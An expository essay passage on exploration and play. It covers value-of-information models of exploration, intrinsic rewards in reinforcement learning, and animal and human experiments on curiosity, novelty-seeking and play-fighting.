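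According to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), every proof of the theorem requires an infinite future and a constant discount factor. An agent with a fixed number of pulls may therefore have to work through the tree. However, the two methods made almost identical choices in tests with two machines and few pulls.

### When this kind of exploration stops

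Katehakis and Derman's tables show how the value of trying a machine depends on how far ahead the agent looks and how much it already knows. The agent estimates the machine's rate at exactly 0.5 in every column below. The rough horizons follow Goodman's rule of thumb that planning for T pulls corresponds to a discount factor of about 1 − 1/T.

| Discount factor | Rough horizon | Index with no evidence | After 9 wins and 9 losses | After 99 wins and 99 losses |
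|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 pulls | 0.559 | 0.509 | 0.501 |
| 0.75 | 4 pulls | 0.621 | 0.519 | 0.502 |
| 0.9 | 10 pulls | 0.703 | 0.537 | 0.504 |

At all three discount factors, an agent with a sure 0.55 available would try an untested machine but not one with nine wins and nine losses. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, confirms the general pattern that the index falls as evidence accumulates if the estimated rate stays the same.

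Information is also worthless when no possible answer would change what the agent does. Suppose the old machine pays 0.7 and the agent has two pulls. A win on the new machine would raise the agent's estimate of it only to 0.667, so the agent would use the old machine on the second pull either way and has no reason to try the new one first. However many pulls are left, an experimenter can produce the same effect by announcing that someone else will pick the machine after the next pull.

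These dependencies can distinguish exploration as a means from exploration as a drive. Suppose a second agent gets a built-in bonus of 0.06 for each pull on an unfamiliar machine. With two pulls left, both agents start with the new machine. On the last pull, or when someone else will make all later choices, the first agent takes the sure 0.55, while the second takes the new machine because 0.5 + 0.06 is more than 0.55. Letting the agents watch a stranger play the new machine 200 times would be a weaker test. The first agent would stop exploring the machine because it had learned the rate, but the second might stop too if watching made the machine familiar.

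Recording how often an agent picks uncertain options is a poor way to tell whether it has a built-in drive to explore or calculates the value of information. Many programs explore by adding a bonus to each option's estimated payoff that grows with their uncertainty about it, then choosing the option with the highest total, or "upper confidence bound". *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) shows that for payoffs with normally distributed noise, the Gittins index, which accounts for the value of information, approaches a bound of this kind as the agent becomes more patient. A patient agent that calculates the value of information will therefore act much as if it had an uncertainty bonus. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to shorten the horizon or remove later choices.

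As with outcome devaluation, an agent with no drive to explore may still fail the test, either out of habit or because it doesn't realise that this is its last pull.

### Optimal learners that settle on the worse option

An agent that explores only for later reward will sometimes stop before it has found the best option. Suppose γ is 0.9, the old machine pays 0.55, and, unknown to the agent, the new machine pays 0.8 on average. The agent tries the new machine because its index, 0.703, is higher than 0.55. But one time in five the first pull loses, and the index drops to 0.5001. The agent then returns to the old machine and never leaves it, because playing the old machine gives it no information about the new one.

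The agent is reasoning correctly. After that loss, it puts the chance that the new machine is the better one at 0.45², or about 20%. It avoids the machine because it expects to lose more by testing it than it would gain from what it learned.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this to a seller that doesn't know how customers will respond to each price it might charge. He showed that a seller who experiments optimally may still settle permanently on the less profitable price. Later economists extended the result to sellers with a much wider choice of prices. Greater patience makes this outcome rarer, because it raises the index and so keeps the agent experimenting for longer. But an agent that discounts the future at all can still give up on the better option.

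Exploring serves an agent's own goals only up to a point. This matters for classifying exploration because people sometimes assume that an animal willing to keep exploring is simply being sensible. If an animal keeps returning to a poor patch long after what it could learn there has stopped being worth the effort, it is either planning for a longer future than the experimenter thinks or getting something from the visits besides useful information.

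The agent's starting beliefs can prevent exploration. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that touching the new machine will break both machines for good. With γ at 0.9, staying with the old machine is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. Touching the new one is worth at most 0.5 × 10 = 5, even if the new machine would otherwise pay on every pull. So the agent never touches the new machine, and it has no other way to learn whether touching it is safe.

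Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary rule of behaviour and construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it.

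While the agent obeys, the dogmatic environment predicts exactly what the ordinary mixture of environments predicts, so no observation counts against it. Let ε be a small positive number, and let values run from 0 to 1. The dogmatic environment keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), which leaves ε/(1 + ε) for everything else. Disobeying can therefore be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent obeys as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than ε. With ε at 0.01, it will obey to avoid the imagined punishment even when it expects obedience to be worth only 0.02. Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that such a prior can keep an agent on any slot machine whose expected payout is above zero.

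These priors are contrived, and an agent with a uniform prior over slot machines doesn't have this problem. But Leike and Hutter argue that nobody has a principled way to pick the right prior for an agent this general, and that acting on whatever prior it has won't produce enough exploration to correct a bad one. They suggest adding a separate component that makes the agent seek knowledge or assume the best about what it hasn't tried. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how plausible it finds each, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. All of these methods make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized its expected reward. A designer who wants an agent to find the best option eventually, whatever it believes at the start, has to build in something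 close to a drive.

### Learning to explore from reward alone

An animal could learn from experience with many similar problems that trying things out early tends to bring more reward later. It could then explore as a means to reward without working through a tree of beliefs. Yan Duan and colleagues, in *RL²* (2016), and Jane Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained artificial networks in roughly this way. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they carry a memory from one step to the next. They were trained to collect more total reward across many different problems, such as sets of slot machines with new payout rates each time. They learned to explore at the start of a problem, although nobody had rewarded them for exploring. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the network learns a way of learning.

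The exploration is a learned means relative to training, but innate relative to what the network learns in one new set of machines, because the network already tends to explore when it starts on them. The network also need not recalculate the value of information for each new problem. If its training problems all lasted 100 pulls, it may well still explore in a problem that lasts only one, and would then fail the last-pull test as an agent with a novelty bonus would.

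In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed much more broadly that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce the abilities associated with intelligence, without a separate objective for each one. Exploration learned from reward alone fits this thesis well. But even if reward is enough to produce exploration, a given animal may not have acquired it that way. Selection may also have supplied a reward for novelty, because an animal that has to learn from scratch that exploring is useful may starve before it does.

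### An experiment with a greedy agent

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, investigated what an agent needs in order to learn exploration from reward. They compared such an agent to a child who plays hide-and-seek repeatedly with the same friends and checks unfamiliar spots because knowing them will help her win later rounds. They proposed that the environment has to recur, so that what the agent learns stays useful, that the agent has to remember what happened, and that training has to credit early actions with rewards that arrive much later.

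The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, retrained to estimate the value of each available action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimate, with no bonus for novelty and no deliberate randomness. One task had three slot machines. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes and earns more for arriving sooner.

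Rentschler and Roberts could vary each condition separately. After each episode, which in the slot-machine task was a single pull, the environment changed with probability 1/n, so the same machines lasted for n pulls on average. They set the agent's memory by limiting how many tokens of the record it could see. Tokens are the small units into which a language model divides its input. They set the horizon with a discount factor between episodes. On their scoring scale, 0 is the average for random choices and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best action.

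| Average pulls before the machines change | Greedy agent | Thompson sampling | Mostly greedy, sometimes random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 |

The greedy agent did better than two standard methods that explore on purpose. Rentschler and Roberts give this result little weight because those methods are designed to do well in the long run and these problems were short. The agent's score at an average of one pull was 0.043, with a margin of error of 0.130, so it was indistinguishable from chance.

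Reducing memory also usually lowered scores. The slot-machine agent scored 0.704 with 1,024 tokens of memory, a best of 0.792 with 256, 0.574 with 128, and −0.052 with 32. Frozen Lake has longer episodes and needed more memory. The score there fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurrence or memory, but they show only that reward disappears, which is weaker evidence. When the machines change after every pull, nothing the agent learns can help it, so every strategy scores about zero whether or not it explores. Thompson sampling explores by design, and its score fell as the greedy agent's did. Similarly, an agent that forgets each result can't benefit from exploring, but it may still explore. A direct test would count how often the agent gives up a better-known payoff to try an uncertain one, as in the choice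 between 0.55 and a uniform prior.

Rentschler and Roberts's maps of where the agent went in Frozen Lake come closer to measuring exploration, but they are hard to interpret. They say the agent visited a broad range of squares early on, but it spent 85% of its time in the first three episodes on two squares and ranged more widely later. They add that some agents never found the goal and wasted time walking into walls, while others found a goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

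The agent also relied on random actions for some of its exploration. Rentschler and Roberts trained it only on records of randomly chosen actions and filled its memory with more random experience before each test. Their results suggest that a greedy agent can learn to explore from data that already covers the options. They don't show that it could gather such data itself, which a designer would need to know before following Rentschler and Roberts' recommendation to drop exploration bonuses.

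The most surprising result came from the third condition, which set the discount factor between episodes to zero. The slot-machine agent then counts only the next payout, so it should stop exploring if it explores for later reward. Yet it scored about as well as before and still seemed to explore. In Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 but stayed well above chance.

Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the network's value estimates vary with the exact contents of its memory, almost as if it were drawing them at random from the range of plausible values. Picking the action with the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. As evidence, they ran the agent repeatedly on the same machines with different random histories, and found that its choices varied a lot at first and less as it gained experience. But an agent that simply relied on its first few results would show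 the same pattern, because small samples differ from one another more than large ones do. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for the effect.

If their explanation is right, the exploration is a side effect of how the network makes its estimates, rather than a calculated means to an end or the product of a reward for novelty. This complicates the horizon test for built-in rewards, because the agent still explored with a discount factor of zero, even though the reward function gave reward only for coins.

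## Exploration rewarded for its own sake

On its last pull at the slot machines, the agent that explores only to win more coins later takes the sure 0.55. An agent with a built-in bonus of 0.1 for trying a new machine values the untried one at 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it pulls that instead. Researchers call such a bonus an intrinsic reward, meaning a reward for novelty, surprise, learning or control that is separate from any outside task. Designers have tried many kinds of intrinsic reward, and some lead agents to behave in ways that hardly look like exploration.

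### Count bonuses, prediction error and information gain

The simplest version rewards an agent for doing what it has seldom done. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a standard bonus for taking action a in state s:

β/√N(s, a)

Here N is the number of times the agent has done this, including the current time, and β sets the size of the bonus. The square root is used because uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

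Video games rarely show exactly the same screen twice, so counting how often each screen has appeared is useless. Bellemare and colleagues instead use a program that assigns each screen a probability, and measure how much that probability rises after one more sighting. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a "pseudo-count" of about 1, and a rise from 1% to 1.1% gives about 10. With a bonus based on pseudo-counts, their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

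Another version rewards surprise. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is either the squared error of the prediction or −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what it then observed. Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). The agents never received the game score, yet with one variant they scored higher than random play in about 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the agent tried not to lose its last life, because losing it brought back the full wall of bricks, which the agent could already predict. The agent had learned to stay alive as a means to its built-in reward for surprise.

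Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If q(w) is the probability it gave to a possible world w beforehand and p(w) the probability it gives afterwards, then

information gain = Σ p(w) × log₂[p(w)/q(w)], summed over all possible worlds.

The table compares the three rewards for the new slot machine and for a coin that the agent knows to be fair.

| Reward | First pull of the new machine | Hundredth flip of the fair coin |
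|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Surprise, −log₂ p | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |

### Losing interest proves little

An agent that explores for its own sake can lose interest once it knows its way around, just as one that explores for a purpose does, because a count bonus shrinks with experience. On its last pull, an agent with β at 0.1 still prefers a new machine that has paid on one of two earlier pulls, because 0.5 + 0.1/√3 is about 0.558, but not one that has paid on two of four, because 0.5 + 0.1/√5 is about 0.545. A rat that sniffs at a new object for ten minutes and then ignores it could therefore be either kind of explorer.

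An experimenter can remove uncertainty about the new machine without making it familiar by truthfully labelling it as paying on half of its pulls. The calculating agent then has nothing to learn and never tries the machine, while the agent with the count bonus still gets its 0.1 for the first pull. An agent rewarded for information gain would also leave the labelled machine alone. To distinguish this agent from the calculating one, the experimenter has to remove the label and offer a last pull. If the information-gain agent values each bit at 0.2, the new machine is then worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.556 to it, and it chooses that machine.

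### Attraction to noise

The fair coin in the table stays surprising however long the agent watches it. An agent rewarded for prediction error may therefore keep watching anything random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains it as a confusion between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with more evidence, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and can't be removed by evidence.

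When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent control it, the agent learned its way through the maze much more slowly, though it sometimes recovered. One earlier remedy was to have the agent predict only the features of a scene that its actions can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails when the agent controls the television, because its actions then affect the static.

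An older remedy is to reward improvement in prediction, or "learning progress". If the agent's error on some event is eₙ before a new observation and eₙ₊₁ after it, the reward is eₙ − eₙ₊₁. Static gives no lasting reward because the error never falls. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several rewards in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which stays the same in half of the grid and changes at random on every visit in the other half. After 35,000 steps with computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for error itself, the program's average error on the predictable cells was 7.11. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07, so the program had learned essentially nothing about those cells. With his later reward for improvement, the average error was 2.94.

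Penalizing noise is another option, but it can keep an agent away from a noisy corridor that leads somewhere interesting. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) therefore proposes a penalty that drops to zero when there is enough to learn a short way ahead.

Attraction to noise is useful evidence for classifying an agent's motives. If an agent keeps watching static long after it could have learned that the static is random, it may have a built-in reward for surprise, because the static contains no information it could use later.

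### An alarm that curious agents leave unexamined

Noise may be a problem only for agents that are still learning or that learn badly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) set learning aside and ask what an agent would do if it maximised its intrinsic reward perfectly. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the machine's display. Playing keeps the display on, and it responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a partly random rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

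Viteri and colleagues judge which choice explores better by comparing the records each would produce, without using any of the rewards. One policy explores at least as well as another if someone with its records could imitate the other's records to any desired accuracy, whatever the world is like. By this standard, inspecting is strictly better than playing. Someone who inspected can imitate a player's records because they know the display's rule and can supply the randomness themselves. The reverse is impossible, because a player who has heard nothing for a million steps still can't tell a late alarm from one that will never ring.

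| What the agent maximises | Choice at startup |
|---|---|
| Count bonuses over any fixed run of 64 steps or more | Plays |
| Surprise, with later rewards discounted | Plays |
| Influence over what it will observe (empowerment) | Plays |
| Information gain, with later rewards discounted | Inspects |
| Information gain, undiscounted and without end | Either |

After inspecting, an agent sees almost nothing but zeros for the rest of the run, so its count bonuses soon shrink. The display keeps supplying more varied observations, as well as surprise and something to control, but none of these gives the agent any information about the alarm.

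Rewarding information gain works better, but only if the agent has a reason to gain information sooner. Viteri and colleagues assume a 50% chance that the alarm never rings and make each longer delay half as likely as the one before, so the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Inspecting gives it 1 of those bits at once, but if it plays instead, it still gains the full 2 bits on average by listening forever. Without discounting, the totals are equal, so the agent has no reason to inspect.

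How a reward measures a change in belief also matters. In another of their examples, an agent can learn four coin tosses at once, or learn only three of them, one at a time. Suppose its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities, Σ|p(w) − q(w)|. Learning all four at once moves its belief in the true combination from 1/16 to 1 and earns 1.875. Each toss learned separately earns 1, so learning only three earns 3, although it is slower and less complete. Information gain correctly ranks the complete answer higher, giving it 4 bits and the other option 3.

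Viteri and colleagues also prove that intrinsic rewards succeed under certain conditions. If the agent considers only finitely many possible worlds, gives each a nonzero probability and doesn't discount future rewards, strictly better exploration always brings a higher total information gain. If some policy explores completely, the policies that maximise the reward are exactly the ones that explore completely. This guarantee doesn't cover the alarm, which could ring after infinitely many different delays. The agent's average uncertainty goes to zero as it listens, even though a very late alarm always remains possible. Complete exploration may also be impossible, as when an agent can open only one of two boxes.

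These are theorems about perfect maximisers in very small worlds, and they don't predict how a trained network would behave. The paper is new, and AI systems contributed to its proofs. But the theorems make it unsafe to assume that an agent with a drive for novelty will seek out the most informative experience. A calculating agent could also skip the inspection if it had no use for the answer.

### Why an outer process would build the drive in

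In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied why evolution or a designer would give an agent intrinsic rewards when these can lead it so far astray. They distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, the score an outside judge gives its life. They tested thousands of reward functions by letting agents learn with each one in many environments, and kept the function whose agents had the highest average fitness.

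In one experiment, an agent lived in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking didn't directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, the best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst increased the penalty for hunger. Every function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst didn't eat often enough.

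Another experiment comes closer to exploration. The grid contained two boxes in randomly chosen corners. To get food, the agent had to open a closed box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions Singh and colleagues searched, the best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open, instead of the usual −0.05. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and began eating steadily as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

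During the first half of such a life, opening boxes can't be a learned means to food, because no box has ever contained any. The reward for opening them is innate, while the agent learns where they are. Singh and colleagues intended to show this division. Their result is less impressive as an account of curiosity, because they had decided in advance that rewards could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes. The search could therefore find a drive to open boxes but not a general interest in new things. They also searched exhaustively, which evolution doesn't do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) uses a more natural process, in which simulated agents inherit their parents' reward functions with mutations and die of hunger or old age.

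Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that designers should often give an agent different goals from their own because the agent has limited abilities. They simulated a bird that hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and a worm may be up to eight steps away. If the bird plans two steps ahead and the worm is six away, it sees no difference between its options and wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues made the bird search systematically by adding a bonus for actions it had not taken recently in its current location.

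The bonus helped most at intermediate planning depths, where it sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all or to one that planned eight or more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, and that an agent without limits never benefits from a reward other than the designer's own. The calculating explorer at the slot machines fits this pattern, since it can work out when exploring is worthwhile.

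Limits other than planning depth can also matter. In another experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead but couldn't see the worm until they were in the same place. In yet another, it could see the worm, but two squares in a dark room looked identical. The table gives worms eaten per step.

| Agent | Worm out of sight | Dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 |
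| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 |
| Near-ideal agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 |

When the worm was out of sight, a bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating. In the dark-room experiment, however, the best reward included a small bonus for untried actions and a heavy penalty for being where the bird's predictions were unreliable, which made it take the longer route. This penalty is almost the opposite of a reward for prediction error, and it makes sense because the bird could never learn to predict the dark room. Animals also have limited foresight and memory, so they would benefit from drives suited to those limits, which could include caution as well as curiosity.

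### Puzzles, stripes and new objects

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. Barto recounts that the monkeys learned to undo the latches without error, and that Harlow and his colleagues proposed a "manipulation drive" to explain the behavior. Other monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places.

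Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists stopped believing that animals explore only because exploring has previously led to food or comfort. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had enough experience to learn such a connection. A learned reward also loses its power unless it continues to predict an innate one, whereas the chance to explore keeps its power without any food. It is hard to see the monkeys' persistence as calculation either, since a monkey that can open a latch every time has little more to find out about it. (For the same reason, it may not be curiosity. Perhaps monkeys enjoy making things move.)

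A 1957 rat experiment is better evidence that learning itself can be attractive. Dember, Earl and Paradise let rats run in a figure-eight track with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. Vertical stripes flicker past a running rat, while horizontal ones hardly change. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes often switched to the vertical ones, but rats that first preferred the vertical ones rarely switched. When one loop had horizontal stripes and the other had plain walls, the rats moved to the stripes. A reward for learning progress would have this effect, because the rats would run out of things to learn in the simpler loop first.

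Animals also avoid new things. In *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) report about as much evidence for avoidance of novelty as for attraction to it, sometimes in the same species. They cite Gershman and Niv's suggestion that animals learn which kinds of situation make novelty dangerous. If so, an experimenter who sees a rat avoid a new object can't conclude that the rat has no drive to explore.

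Some researchers have looked for such a drive in the zona incerta, a thin region below the thalamus. In 2021, Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues reported that mice investigated new objects and unfamiliar mice more thoroughly when certain inhibitory neurons there were activated, and less thoroughly when they were silenced. In 2022, Takaya Ogasawara and colleagues studied monkeys that could make a new object appear by looking at a familiar one, but got no extra juice for doing so. Many neurons in the zona incerta became more active when a new object was about to appear, and the monkeys sought novelty less when the experimenters inactivated the region. Much of the signal seemed to come from a part of the temporal cortex involved in recognising objects.

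This is the kind of causal evidence that researchers lack for a status drive. It shows that the brain has a circuit for seeking novelty that doesn't depend on expecting juice. But adult monkeys have had years to learn that new things can be worth looking at, so the circuit alone doesn't prove that the urge is innate. Even an innate urge for novelty would depend on learning, because an animal can recognize an object as new only if it remembers others.

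### Paying for news that changes nothing

An agent that gives up reward for information it can't use is the clearest exception to the value-of-information account. Pigeons seem to do this. In an experiment published in 2010, Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall let pigeons choose between two options. One delivered food 20% of the time, and a coloured light signalled several seconds in advance whether food was coming. The other delivered food 50% of the time, with lights that didn't predict the outcome. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, though it gave them 60% less food and they couldn't use the advance notice.

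A preference for information would explain this, but so would secondary (or "conditioned") reinforcement, which gave the whir of the can opener its value for the cat. The light that always precedes food has a value of 1, while the uninformative lights have a value of 0.5. A pigeon that weighted each signal by how often it appeared would compare 0.2 with 0.5 and choose correctly. If the pigeons were instead drawn to the best signal and gave little weight to how rarely it appeared, they would compare 1 with 0.5 and choose as they did.

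Later work favours this explanation. Aaron Smith and Zentall reported in 2016 that pigeons were roughly indifferent between an option that always gave food and one that gave food half the time but signalled the outcome in advance. Both options can produce a signal that is always followed by food, so the difference in the amount of food apparently mattered little. In older experiments that James Dinsmoor reviewed in 1983, pigeons worked to see a signal of good news but generally not one of bad news, although both are equally informative. The pigeons' preference is therefore poor evidence for curiosity. They have learned to like a particular light, and in this artificial choice that learning leads them to eat less.

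An experiment with monkeys provides stronger evidence. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka in which monkeys chose between two targets before receiving either a large or a small drink, with even odds. One target turned into a reliable sign of which drink was coming, and the other turned into a meaningless pattern. The choice didn't affect the average size of the drink, but the monkeys soon consistently preferred the informative target. An ordinary value function can't explain this preference. If the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, the signs that predict them are also worth 1 and 0, so the informative target is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the uninformative one.

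Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from dopamine neurons, which respond when an animal gets more or less reward than it expected. These neurons fired slightly more just before an informative sign than before a meaningless one, when the monkey didn't yet know which drink it would get. In a later study by Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys gave up some juice to see the informative sign. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, some neurons tracked the expected information and others tracked the value of the juice.

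So the monkeys' brains treat advance information as something like a reward. Monkeys might still give extra weight to good news, as pigeons seem to. But the separate neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex make it harder to explain their preference purely as a liking for signs that juice is coming.

### Human exploration has both components

People explore partly as a means to later reward. The best evidence comes from the horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues published in 2014. Players choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenters dictate the first four pulls of each game, so that in some games the player sees three results from one machine and only one from the other. If players chose these pulls themselves, they would mostly pull the machine that looked better, so the less familiar machine would usually also be the one that looked worse. After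 the dictated pulls, players choose freely for either one more pull or six.

Wilson and colleagues compared the first free pull in short and long games. Players had the same amount of information at that point in both, but they could use what the pull revealed only in the long games. They chose the less familiar machine more often in the long games, and they also chose more erratically, which is another way to explore. A fixed liking for unfamiliar machines would have had the same effect in both kinds of game, so the increase must depend on the later pulls. The result doesn't show that people work through a tree of future beliefs. They could simply have picked up the habit of trying things early in long games, and exploring would then still be a learned means to an end.

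The horizon task can't rule out that people also have a fixed liking for the unknown, since a dislike of uncertain odds could hide it. Better evidence that people explore for its own sake comes from their interest in information they can't use. Oudeyer and colleagues report that people in an experiment by Kang and colleagues would pay more for the answers to trivia questions when they were more curious about them. Those people might have hoped to use the answers in a later quiz, but that can't explain a 2016 experiment by Daniel Bennett and colleagues, in which people gave up money to learn the result of a lottery early, though they could do nothing about it.

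The people in the lottery experiment wanted the result for some reason other than its use, perhaps to relieve suspense. This doesn't show that they were born with the desire, because adults have spent decades finding answers useful and could have come to want them out of habit. Habit is a less likely explanation for exploration in infants. Oudeyer and colleagues describe how infants grasp, throw and bite every new object they meet, and cite experiments by Kidd and colleagues in which infants preferred to look at sequences that were neither very simple nor very complex.

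## Classifying play

An infant who throws a new cup on the floor may be finding out what cups do. By the twentieth throw, the infant has little left to learn, and most adults would say that the infant is playing. Play often begins when exploration ends, and it is harder to explain than exploration because the player no longer seems to be learning much and gets no other visible benefit.

### Five criteria

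People usually recognise play by sympathy, because a dog looks as if it is having the kind of fun they would have. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, points out that this is little help with turtles, fish or insects. He proposes five criteria, and a behaviour has to meet each of them in at least one respect before he calls it play:

- Some part of the behaviour does nothing for the animal's survival at the time.
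- The animal does it spontaneously, voluntarily, for pleasure or for its own sake.
- It differs from the serious version, for example by being incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or too early in life.
- The animal repeats it, though not in a rigid form.
- It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and not under serious stress.

A Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington behaved in ways that qualify as play. She seized old shoes and drink cans and shook them as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them, and she played tug-of-war with her favourite keeper. Burghardt divides animal play into locomotor play (running, leaping, twisting), object play (carrying, dropping, biting things) and social play (chasing, wrestling). The three types can occur together, as when two dogs race for a stick and then pull at either end of it.

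These criteria leave open whether play is a built-in drive. A behaviour can meet the motive criterion just by being voluntary, so a girl who joins a football game to make friends counts as playing, even if the game is partly a means to that end. Burghardt also counts gourmet cooking and doodling as play.

Most of the relevant experiments concern play-fighting in young rats. One rat tries to nuzzle the nape of another's neck, and the other often rolls onto its back, which leaves the first standing over it in a "pin". In a serious fight, rats instead try to bite each other's flanks and rump. Findings from these experiments may not apply to other species or other kinds of play, such as a kitten playing with a piece of string.

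### Rats reared alone, and rats without a cortex

In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp housed 15-day-old rats with their mother and other pups, with other pups only, or alone. From day 24 they housed every rat alone and observed play between pairs raised the same way. The rats isolated from day 15 wrestled as often as the others and made more of the contacts with a partner's back that usually start play. Ikemoto and Panksepp conclude that the basic motivation to play is largely independent of earlier learning. The isolated rats had some social experience from their first two weeks in a litter, but they missed nine days in which the other rats could have learned that wrestling leads to something good.

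For *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992) removed the cortex from newborn rats and let them grow up. These rats attacked their playmates and defended themselves as often as intact rats did. But between days 25 and 40, when rats play most, they produced only half as many pins. Pellis and colleagues traced this to how the rats defended themselves. The rats without a cortex used the defences of adult rats, which are less likely to end in a pin, and the difference shrank as the intact rats grew up and began to use the same defences.

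In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) also found about half the usual number of pins when two decorticated rats played together, but a normal number when one played with an intact rat. The decorticated rats invited play as often as the controls, and an electronic platform detected no difference in how vigorously the pairs moved. Panksepp and colleagues suspect that the decorticated rats had trouble with movement and touch. Removing only the parietal cortex, which handles touch, cut pinning by 65%, and numbing the skin of the upper back then eliminated it.

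The two groups therefore explain the missing pins differently but agree that the urge to play survived. The rats lost some of their ability to adjust their play. *The modulation of play fighting in rats* reports that rats without a motor cortex no longer changed their defences as they got older, though they still treated different partners differently.

This is good evidence that rats don't need a cortex to want to play. They may still have learned to want it, because the surgeons left the striatum and amygdala in place, and Byrnes counts both among the parts of the brain that learn. The evidence from the isolated rats makes that less likely. Cannell objects that rats rely on their cortex somewhat less than cats and dogs do, and much less than primates do. If he is right, the operated rats are a poor guide to children's play.

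### Play after deprivation

Rats play more after a period without playmates, just as animals get hungrier the longer they go without food. Laboratories routinely use this effect. In *Evaluation of the Effects of Enlarged Housing on Social Play and Reward*, experimenters kept each rat alone for two and a half hours before every test so that its motivation to play would be about half its maximum.

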